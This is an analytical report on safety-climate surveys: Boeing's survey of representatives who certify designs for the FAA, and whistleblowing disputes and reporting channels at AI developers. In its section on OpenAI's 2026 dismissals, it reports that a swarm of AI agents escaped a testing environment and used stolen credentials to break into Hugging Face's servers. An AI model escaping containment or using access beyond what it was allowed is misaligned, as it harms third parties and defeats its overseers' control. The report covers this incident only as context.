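An outside review of a risky plan helps only if the reviewers are free to object. Many of the people who check Boeing's new designs on behalf of the US government are Boeing employees, and in November 2016 the company surveyed them about undue pressure. Of the 523 who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure in their work and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Many respondents were engineers who review analyses and test results, which is closer to AI research than drilling is.

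### How Boeing employees certify for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), the FAA does not have enough staff to review all of Boeing's designs, so it delegates much of the work to Boeing under an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing engineers produce an analysis or test to show that part of the design meets the safety rules, and another Boeing employee, known as an authorized representative, decides on the FAA's behalf whether it does.

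While making that decision, the representative is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But Boeing sets the representative's pay and decides on promotions, and rejecting a colleague's analysis can delay an aircraft and cost the company money. If the representative yields to that pressure and approves the analysis, the FAA may never learn that anyone had doubts.

Boeing used its senior engineers to develop cheaper ways of showing that a design met the rules. Some of these engineers were also representatives, so Boeing could ask them to approve proposals they had helped to write.

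Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight control software that relied on a single sensor wrongly pushed the nose down. Boeing employees had signed off on the software's final design after a redesign made it significantly riskier, according to Aviacionaldia (2021). The FAA's review also failed. John Hamilton, chief engineer of Boeing's commercial airplanes division, testified that the FAA had reviewed the safety assessment for several months before letting a representative approve it.

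### What the survey asked

Boeing's slides on the survey, which the U.S. House of Representatives later printed in a hearing record, give these results.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I understand the process for reporting undue pressure | 97% |
| I understand what is and is not undue pressure | 93% |
| I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure | 39% |
| I have experienced undue pressure from beyond my direct reporting structure | 24% |
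| I am comfortable raising potential undue pressure with my management | 90% |
| I am confident the process will effectively address the issue | 82% |
| I am concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure | 29% |

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) confirms the 39% figure and reports over 520 respondents. The 29% figure is in the slides and in a letter to colleagues by DeFazio and Larsen (2019), who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee.

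The committee described the 39% as people who "believed they had experienced undue pressure", but the statement they agreed with was weaker. It referred to "potential" pressure, which could include a conversation that only made someone uneasy. The 24% who said they had experienced undue pressure from outside their own reporting structure are a more reliable minimum, though that figure leaves out pressure from a representative's own managers.

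Of the roughly 204 people who perceived potential pressure, 20% had perceived it once and 65% a few times. The other 15%, about 31 people, had perceived it several times or frequently. Boeing defined undue pressure broadly, to include threats and bullying but also giving a representative too little time or "shopping" for one who would agree with management. In their comments, respondents often mentioned workload and schedules. They thought their direct managers tended to understand the problem and that concerns often stemmed from more senior managers. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon and at Texas City had also trusted the managers nearest to them more than those higher up.

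Although 90% were comfortable reporting pressure to their management, 29% worried about the consequences. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% of respondents, or about 99 people, were comfortable reporting pressure but still worried. Similarly, at least 11% thought the process would resolve the issue but worried about reporting it. These answers make sense if a company can fix a reported problem and still hold the report against the person who made it at their next pay review.

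The 29% is not comparable with the Deepwater Horizon result, because Boeing did not ask about reporting one's own mistakes. Respondents commented that they would have preferred a neutral option. Without one, unsure respondents had to choose a side, and the slides do not show how many did so reluctantly.

The slides also omit the number of people invited. Boeing had about 1,400 people in this role in 2021. If it had as many in 2016, the response rate was about 37%, far below the IAEA's guideline, and the most worried representatives may not have answered.

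### Who saw the results

Boeing presented the results to the representatives at a meeting for the whole team, whereas Transocean's crew apparently never received the results of their survey. The hearing record dates Boeing's slides to November 2016, but the slides describe FAA interviews that ran until January 2017, so the meeting was probably in early 2017.

The company planned to interview representatives in high-risk areas during internal audits, allow anyone to submit a concern, and replace a paper form with software that tracked each case. It expected to have the new procedure and software in the second quarter of 2017. The FAA certified the 737 MAX on March 8 that year, so these changes came too late to protect anyone working on that approval.

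Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the U.S. House of Representatives in October 2019 that the company had shared the results with the FAA and acted on them. Hamilton added that the FAA had audited Boeing's response and agreed with it. Neither gave a date, so it is unclear whether the FAA had the results before it certified the aircraft.

The FAA had also interviewed about 50 representatives and, according to Boeing's slides, found no case of undue pressure that had gone unaddressed. If those 50 resembled the survey respondents, about 20 had perceived potential undue pressure and about 15 were concerned about reporting it. Both results can be right, since some respondents wrote that they dealt with pressure themselves, and others may have been afraid to tell the FAA.

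Some FAA employees who oversaw Boeing and other manufacturers said in a survey that they also feared retribution from their bosses and faced pressure from the companies, according to the news report *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers*. A representative considering going to the FAA could not be sure that its staff would be free to help.

The public learned of Boeing's survey almost three years after it took place, and after both crashes. Bloomberg, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that an individual had given the survey to the House committee and it was not among the documents Boeing had formally turned over. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, called the source a whistleblower and displayed the slides at the October 2019 hearing.

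DeFazio quoted the 29%. Muilenburg replied that over 90% were comfortable raising issues and 97% understood how to do so. All these figures are correct, but the 97% shows only that people knew how to report pressure, and someone who knows how can still be afraid to do it. The committee later complained that Muilenburg had ignored the 39%.

None of this establishes that anyone pressured the representatives who worked on the 737 MAX. The survey covered a range of airliners, and the comments singled out the 787 and Boeing's services business as areas of concern. The slides don't separate results by aircraft program, so the problem could also have been worse on the 737 MAX than the overall figures suggest.

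### Whether the pressure eased

When Boeing surveyed the representatives again in 2019, 44% reported undue pressure and 37% expressed concern, apparently about retaliation, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. Both figures were higher than in 2016, despite the changes Boeing had planned. If about 500 people answered in 2019, the rise in concern from 29% to 37% is probably more than chance, while the rise in pressure could be chance. These increases do not prove that Boeing's changes failed, because the wording may have changed, and at least one of the crashes had happened by then, which could have worsened the answers.

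The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about potential undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, Claims Journal (2020) reports. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties for violations that included such pressure. The FAA interviewed 32 representatives that year, and 11 voiced concerns. One said that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing", according to HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. The FAA wrote to Boeing that the company's culture appeared to make it harder for representatives to communicate openly with the agency.

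Eleven out of 32 is 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 52% if the FAA chose the representatives at random. That is compatible with Boeing's surveys but very different from the FAA's interviews in 2016 and early 2017, which led to no findings. Pressure may have grown after those interviews, but it seems at least as likely that the FAA asked harder questions after the crashes and representatives answered more freely.

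For its next survey, Boeing hired an outside firm, Integrity Lab, and published a summary. About 24% of respondents had some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. That is clearly better than in 2019 but only about five points better than in 2016, and the surveys did not use identical statements. Asked whether interference by management had changed, 49% said it had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse. The 45% could include both people who had never experienced interference and people who still did.

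### The expert panel's report of February 2024

Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing in 2020. The review panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA and studied seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. Its members had signed agreements not to disclose Boeing's proprietary information, and their report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, gives no percentages from the surveys. As with Telos's survey at Texas City, the public can read the conclusions but cannot tell how many employees were afraid.

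The panel found that many employees did not know about Boeing's efforts to improve its safety culture or understand their purpose. In 2019, Boeing had launched Speak Up, an internal website for reporting concerns. Employees preferred to tell their managers. They did not trust that reports on the website were anonymous, were unsure when to use it instead of other channels, and did not always hear what had happened to their reports.

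That preference may be a sign of trust, and telling a good manager can often solve a problem faster than reporting it through a website. But the panel could not verify that managers systematically recorded and resolved the concerns they heard, and many never reached the company's safety management system. As with BP's hotline, one could therefore conclude little from a small number of Speak Up reports.

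Managers who decided pay, promotions and discipline could also investigate reports from their own staff. The panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report for fear of retaliation. Promising anonymity does not solve the problem, because a manager who knows which engineer worked on a part can often guess who complained about it.

In 2021 Boeing moved management of the representatives away from the design engineers, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for the representatives. The FAA panel thought the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. Some representatives said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Others had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so the reorganization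 had given them little protection.

The panel heard these accounts in interviews. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members thought employees were treating the interviews as an audit. This probably made people more guarded, so the panel may have heard about less retaliation than there was. But the report does not give the number of representatives who described retaliation, and assignments can change for other reasons.

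The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to protect the representatives were working. Boeing produced none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring them. This is surprising because Boeing had been asking representatives about pressure since at least 2016. Perhaps it did not regard the surveys as a test of those measures. But repeating the same statements every year would have been an easy way to find out whether representatives felt safer.

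The panel recommended regular safety culture surveys, with assessments by both outside specialists and Boeing's own staff. It said Boeing's leaders should get the results promptly and track each corrective action until it was complete. The panel did not ask Boeing to publish the results or give them to the FAA, so another whistleblower might have to disclose them, as one did in 2019.

In a September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking their completion. Boeing can complete a recommendation by writing a new procedure or explaining Speak Up's anonymity better, even if employees don't come to trust the procedure or the anonymity. To learn whether fewer representatives are afraid, the FAA would need to see how they now respond to the 2016 survey's statement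 about consequences, and how many decline to answer.

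## What AI developers' employees have said about raising concerns

Boeing's surveys measured what percentage of engineers worried about what would happen if they reported pressure. But the evidence about staff at frontier AI developers comes mostly from open letters, lawsuits, former employees, and the companies' descriptions of their own policies. Some employees have clearly feared reprisal, and several say they lost their jobs for raising concerns, but this evidence can't show how common the fear is.

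### Exit agreements and the letter of June 2024

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company. Former employees who criticized it could lose their shares, which could be worth a great deal of money. After some staff objected, OpenAI said it would release past employees from these terms, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Former employees' silence before then is therefore poor evidence that they had no concerns. A staff survey would not reach them, because they had already left the company.

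On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, and that ordinary whistleblower laws helped little because they deal with illegal conduct and many risks from AI were not yet regulated.

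The signers asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support open debate among their staff. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. If those routes failed, they asked that companies not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public.

Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This is consistent with fear of reprisal, although some may only have wanted to avoid publicity. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed under his own name, credited the company for changing its exit terms but wrote that staff "may still fear other forms of retaliation", such as dismissal or a lawsuit.

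OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and noted that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. In July, insiders complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require permission before they could raise concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent that, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Between July and October, *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman* asked OpenAI's chief executive about the company's protections for whistleblowers, citing a discrepancy between his public comments and reports of what the company had done.

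OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers that spring, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what the two had leaked. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner later said that he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo on the company's defenses against espionage. This is only his account, but if it is right, OpenAI reprimanded him for using its most senior internal channel.

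In disputes like these, the company and the employee may be describing the same act. A driller can report a dropped wrench without revealing anything of commercial value, but a researcher who wants to explain a safety problem to an outsider usually has to describe how a model works or how the company tests it, which the company may consider a trade secret. An AI developer can therefore believe it is punishing someone for mishandling information, while that person's colleagues conclude that the punishment was for raising a concern.

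### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

The best-documented dispute of this kind began with a security incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack.

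About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. On October 8, the three published a four-page letter saying that what the company was saying about their dismissals had made current employees "afraid to speak", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

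Each described a different explanation from OpenAI. Korbak said the company cited how he communicated with METR, but only verbally and without specifying what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove that access.

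OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It told journalists that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the memo, the leader also endorsed the three researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

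According to a more specific account that emerged later that month, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Disappearing messages would make it hard for an employer to verify that nobody had shared secrets, which could explain why OpenAI spoke of a breach of trust. They are also a common privacy setting, and the researchers maintain that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

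The published evidence is not enough to decide who is right. Colleagues could still be afraid even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. They would know that a security guard had walked Korbak out of the building and that he had been the company's contact with METR, but not which message or document had broken the rules. Other employees whose jobs included talking to outside evaluators could not tell from this what was still safe to say.

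The letter is weak evidence of how common this fear was. Its writers had just lost their jobs and were disputing the reasons, and they did not say how many colleagues had told them they were afraid. A survey in October might have shown how common the fear was, if people had trusted it enough to take part.

On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked it to explain by November 13 what the three dismissed employees had shared and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers said that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship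 on time.

In the lawmakers' account of that episode, two employees noticed a hazard and told the right managers, who put the schedule first, as managers at Texas City had. Both employees could truthfully have said on a questionnaire that they were able to raise concerns without fear. To detect this problem, a company would also have to ask whether raising a concern changes anything.

Early in 2026, OpenAI faced a dispute over its firing of a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, an accusation she called "absolutely false". In the same week, a researcher who had resigned over the company's advertising strategy explained her reasons in the New York Times.

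However, in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The signers probably did not expect to be punished for every public statement about safety. But signing a letter with a thousand others is much less risky than reporting a particular failure on one's own team, especially when some executives were also calling for a slowdown. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon were similarly willing to raise general concerns but much less willing to report their own mistakes.

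### Disputes at other developers

Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in a California state court, alleging that xAI fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok. He now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

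The engineer, Devin Kim, left xAI in September 2025 and filed the suit nine months later. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Kim had worried Grok might help people obtain information about weapons of mass destruction. Kim argues in the complaint that his concerns were confirmed when Grok produced hateful posts and compared itself to Hitler. The posts suggest that his concern about hateful output was reasonable, but they do not show why xAI dismissed him, and the complaint presents only his side of the case.

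For Microsoft and Google, the known cases are older or concern other kinds of harm. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, has collected several. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualized pictures. Microsoft kept the product on the market but later updated some of its safety features. At Google, Timnit Gebru's manager approved her paper on AI ethics, but executives then blocked its publication. According to AIWI, the company then pushed her out.

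In all six cases where AIWI names the whistleblower, the person tried internal channels first and then went outside the company, and the company eventually changed something. These outcomes are an encouraging sign that speaking out has an effect, but much of the pattern comes from which cases become known. People whose manager fixes the problem after one conversation don't become known whistleblowers, and neither do people who give up after the first refusal. The six cases therefore cannot show how often internal channels work, or how many people never use them.

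Meta's best-known dispute was with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical book about the company. Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting the book. She did not work on AI models, but AI researchers at Meta could reasonably wonder whether the company would treat them the same way. Transformer also cites reports that layoffs in October 2025 fell heavily on staff who reviewed Meta's projects for safety and privacy risks, which would mean Meta lost some of the people best placed to report problems.

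None of these disputes involves Anthropic, the developer of Claude. One of its researchers resigned in 2026 with dire warnings about where the technology was heading, but NPR attributes the resignation partly to the attack on Hugging Face and does not mention retaliation by Anthropic. A lack of public disputes may mean that employees feel safe or that those who feel unsafe have kept quiet, so it is no substitute for asking them.

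### The companies' reporting channels

Most of these companies have formal ways to report a concern, and several have improved them since 2024. OpenAI (2026) describes a policy that forbids harassment and retaliation and recognizes employees' right to go to government agencies. Since April 2024, staff have also been able to report anonymously at any hour through its Integrity Line. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and the board's audit committee may hear about some of them.

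The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, asked companies about such policies in 2025. The table gives some of their answers, taken from *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No, but Anthropic expected to share more soon | The code of conduct is public; there are also internal policies | No |
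| What does it cover? | Breaches of the law or the company's safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to suppress concerns | The same, plus misleading statements about AI capabilities | The same as Anthropic | Breaches of the law |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection; named reports are confidential | Yes, with technical protection; named reports are confidential | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but the policy specifies no technical protection |
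| Does it protect reports to outsiders? | Fully | Fully | Fully | Only reports to a regulator |

xAI's policy is clearly the narrowest. An engineer there who thought a chatbot might help someone build a weapon, but could not point to a broken law, would have no explicit protection under it. Kim's warnings about Grok may have raised exactly this difficulty.

When asked about protection for disclosures to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI chose the option for full protection. But it added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws. An employee who relied on the one-word answer could have believed that the policy covered a conversation with a safety researcher at Redwood Research, but the note makes that much less certain because Redwood is not such an agency.

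After the row over exit agreements, OpenAI told the institute that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses, except where it and an employee have both agreed not to criticize each other. Its confidentiality clauses could limit what people disclose publicly, but not what they tell a regulator or report internally. Anthropic said its agreements contain no non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns.

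Google DeepMind claimed the strictest deadlines for handling reports. It promised to acknowledge a report within seven days and reach an outcome within 90, and to let employees go to regulators if it missed those deadlines. OpenAI and xAI set no deadlines. Speed matters more at an AI developer than at a refinery because the developer can train and release a new model within months, so a slow investigation may finish after the decision it was meant to inform.

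Transformer also criticizes OpenAI's channels for running through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if an employee who raised a concern later sued. Boeing's engineers faced a similar problem when the managers who decided their pay could also investigate their reports. All four companies told the institute that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval, which would help if employees believed it.

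The companies' answers describe written rules, which are espoused values in Schein's terms. An employee deciding whether to report a mistake will pay more attention to what happened to the last person who did. A policy that forbids dismissal would do little to reassure a researcher who expects duller assignments after filing a report. AIWI's *Call on AI companies* argues that internal channels have to work reliably because employees naturally try them first. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, where three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the problem inside their organizations. That figure covers only people who eventually reported, so it does not show how many employees say nothing.

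Figures on how many people use the channels would help a little. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, has asked companies to publish them, along with the outcome of each report. When Transformer wrote about this in December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to doing so, and Anthropic was about to publish its policy. The figures would need careful interpretation, because a small number of reports may mean that few workers know about the channel or trust it, as happened with BP's hotline.

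### A survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative

AIWI and Coventry University in England developed the closest thing to an industry-wide safety climate survey. The university's ethics board approved the questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The core questions take about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The survey covers people's awareness of concerns that could be raised, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns, and the channels open to them. Respondents can also book an encrypted interview.

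To protect anonymity, AIWI advises respondents to use a personal device on a private network, does not record internet addresses, and lets them skip any question, including which company they work for. It therefore cannot check respondents against a staff list. Instead, it relies on where it shared the survey link, asks about trivial details that only insiders would know, and removes answers that contradict each other. These checks should catch careless impostors, but probably not a former employee or a former employee's well-informed friend.

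One of the checks may also worry the people AIWI most wants to hear from. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey's page, but further down it says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different things, such as internet addresses and the time spent on each question. Someone who fears dismissal and has heard that OpenAI checked employees' phones might leave the page without finding out what AIWI means.

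AIWI promises a report, but the survey's page gives neither results nor the number of respondents. Even a large number of respondents would not make the sample representative, because people choose whether to take part. Those with a grievance have more reason to answer a whistleblowing group's questions. Suppose that 10,000 people are eligible and 1,000 of them fear reprisal. If 10% of the fearful employees and 1% of the others answer, 53% of the 190 responses will report fear, although the true figure is 10%. The error could also go the other way if fear kept people from answering. If only 0.5% of the fearful employees answered, about 5% of the responses would report fear.

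The survey should be more useful for learning what people fear. If many respondents described the same obstacle, such as not knowing whether they may talk to an outside evaluator, a company could remove it without knowing exactly how common it was. AIWI has said it will not compare or rank the companies. That removes one reason for respondents to exaggerate, but also means the report will probably not show whether fear is worse at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

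One AI developer, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. An employee who learned of the letter might hesitate to open AIWI's survey, even at home.

### Whether the developers survey their own staff

Any of the six companies could survey its employees about raising concerns, and would have a complete list of people to invite. Large employers commonly run staff surveys, so some of the six may already ask about speaking up. OpenAI's account of its policy, last dated January 2026, doesn't mention such a survey. The answers that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI gave the Future of Life Institute don't mention one either, but the institute did not ask about surveys. It published no answers from Meta or Microsoft.

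Those two documents are not enough to conclude that no developer surveys its staff or that none has published a result. A company could publish results in a system card (the document that accompanies a new model), a risk report or a securities filing. It could also keep them from the public, as Boeing did with its 2016 survey.

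## Whether a survey at an AI developer would detect fear of reporting

If fear of reprisal were common at an AI developer, an anonymous survey with the right questions would probably detect it. The survey would not measure precisely how common the fear was, and it could easily miss fear confined to one small team. AI staff also have reasons a rig crew did not have for distrusting an employer's survey.

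### Frightened people do answer surveys

The Deepwater Horizon review is the best evidence that a survey can detect fear of reporting. The interviews mostly gave an impression of trust, but on the questionnaire fewer than half of respondents said they could report their own risky actions without fear. Without the questionnaire, the reviewers would probably have missed most of that fear.

A survey that asked only whether workers felt encouraged to suggest safety improvements would also have missed the fear of reporting. Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) reports that more than 97% of the rig's workers felt encouraged to do so. If 41 people answered both questions, at least 40 felt encouraged to make suggestions but only 19 felt able to report their own mistakes, so at least 21 gave the favorable answer about suggestions without feeling able to report mistakes.

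People in other jobs have also given unflattering answers. Lloyd's Register more recently surveyed yacht crews and shore staff, and IIMS's *LR survey warns fatigue, inconsistent leadership and reluctance to speak* lists reluctance to speak among the main findings. In an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, described in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Neither survey came from the respondents' own employer, which probably made it easier to be candid. But Boeing surveyed its own employees, and 29% of respondents still said they worried about what would happen if they reported pressure.

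There is also some evidence from the technology industry. The management researchers Detert and Treviño studied a Fortune 500 high-tech company that had run its own "speak up" survey. According to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, they used the scores to pick four units, in matched pairs of high and low scorers, and conducted 89 interviews there. The survey had at least found differences between units that seemed worth investigating.

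### Silence that does not feel like fear

A survey that asks only about fear will miss people who keep quiet for other reasons. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They interviewed people at a large corporation, then used a survey to check whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. In two further studies, they developed survey measures for five of the beliefs. These measures helped predict who stayed silent, even after controlling for other explanations.

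The blog post *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five beliefs. Employees may assume that criticism will offend whoever is responsible for what they criticize. They may think that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they should not go over the boss's head, or that they should not embarrass the boss. Only the fifth belief, that speaking up has bad consequences, closely resembles fear of reprisal. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people may experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" instead of fear. Such a person could honestly answer on a survey that they are not afraid, and still say nothing when something goes wrong.

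The belief about solid data seems especially likely to matter at an AI developer. A researcher who sees a model behave strangely in two test runs out of 50 may want to run 500 more before mentioning it, and the company may release the model in the meantime. This is an inference, since Detert and Edmondson did not study AI researchers. But Edmondson reports in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that, in interviews with more than 230 employees of a multinational high-tech company, people held back even suggestions for improving a work process, though they had little apparent reason to expect punishment for them.

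High pay and advanced degrees do not seem to make employees less likely to stay silent. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, by Detert, Burris and Harrison, used data from 439 full-time employees and found no statistical differences in withholding by gender, education or income.

*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review of 20 studies, found that between 20% and 91% of workers with a work-related injury or illness did not report it to management or to a compensation program. Their reasons included fear, the effort of reporting and not knowing how to report.

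The psychologist Tahira Probst and colleagues found that 81% of eligible injuries went unreported in organizations with a poor safety climate and 47% in those with a good one, according to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*. The difference supports using climate surveys, but nearly half of the injuries went unreported even where the climate was good. The systematic review also found the link between safety climate and underreporting inconsistent across studies, so a developer can't assume from good survey scores that it hears about most mistakes.

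Washington State University's *accident under reporting and safety climate*, a page on Probst's research, explains that a worker may fail to report an accident to the employer, or the employer may fail to report it to the regulator. Probst's percentages may include some accidents that workers reported but employers did not. A staff survey can help explain why workers keep quiet, but it reveals little about what managers do with the reports they receive.

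### How AI staff differ from a rig crew

None of these studies took place at an AI developer, so applying their findings to one requires some guesswork about how its staff differ from other workers.

Some specialist jobs at AI developers have only one holder. Tomek Korbak, for instance, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, so a survey answer from "the person who deals with METR" would not have been anonymous. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees and its survey asks for their function, seniority and office. With 40 functions, five levels and four offices, there are 800 possible combinations, with fewer than four people in each on average. Rigs have small specialist teams too, but an AI developer also has unusually good tools for comparing an anonymous comment with everything else its staff have written. No published account shows that any developer has done this, though employees may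 still consider the possibility.

AI staff have more to lose because they often receive part of their pay as shares that vest over several years, and someone who is dismissed usually forfeits the unvested part. At a privately held company, staff may also have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organizes, to turn their shares into cash. OpenAI's old exit agreements put even vested shares at risk. How much this deters AI staff from reporting problems is unknown, but similar concerns discourage reporting in other jobs. *Safety Climate and Injuries* notes that up to two-thirds of injuries may go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of valued incentives. In a US Army study described in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report*, soldiers did not report 49% of their injuries to medical staff, and worry about future career opportunities was among the most common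 reasons.

A well-known AI researcher can probably find another job faster than a driller can. Studies in Italy and the United States found that people reported fewer accidents as their jobs became less secure. An engineer with other job offers may therefore speak more freely than a rig worker, but a junior colleague whose visa depends on the job may not.

Leak investigations create a problem for AI developers' employees that rig crews hardly face. An employee who remembers OpenAI's dismissals over alleged leaks might hesitate to describe a safety problem in a survey's comment box, especially if an outside firm runs the survey, because the comment could count as a disclosure. A developer could remove this worry fairly easily by stating in writing that nothing employees tell the survey firm breaches their confidentiality agreements.

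Employees may also doubt that the survey is private. Lloyd's Register's reviewers came aboard the Deepwater Horizon, whereas an AI developer would probably email its employees a link, which they would open on a company laptop. Employees who have heard the reports that OpenAI checked researchers' personal phones may assume that their employer can see their survey answers too. *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias*, a study of health surveys, explains that people who fear being traced may refuse to take part, skip the sensitive questions or change their answers. An analyst can count refusals and skipped questions but can't distinguish changed answers from honest ones.

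Belief in the company's mission could make employees either less or more willing to report problems, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger. Some people join an AI developer because they think its success will make the technology safer, and they may keep quiet about a failure that could help a less careful rival. A survey question about reprisal would not detect silence that comes from loyalty. Colleagues who share the mission can also make dissent feel like betrayal. *Be a Model, Not a Critic* cites research in which employees associated speaking up with labels such as "trouble maker" and feared becoming outcasts. But someone who took the job to make AI safer also has a strong reason to object when the company is careless, and more than a thousand AI employees signed the July 2026 letter calling for slower development.

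The last difference is that AI staff have no settled list of what to report. Kicks, gas leaks and dropped objects on a rig are recognizable events with names. An AI developer has a few equivalents, such as a break-in to its servers, but researchers could reasonably disagree about whether a hurried safety test or an odd answer from a model counts as an incident. In the systematic review of injuries, workers also kept quiet because they thought an injury was minor or part of the job. If a survey asks AI staff whether they can "report safety incidents", some will think of stolen model weights and others of a bug in a test, so their answers will not be comparable.

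These differences make it unwise for an AI developer to copy an offshore questionnaire. A survey could still be useful, because most of the differences affect how many people answer and what they have in mind when they do, and the developer can address both.

### What a company-wide percentage can hide

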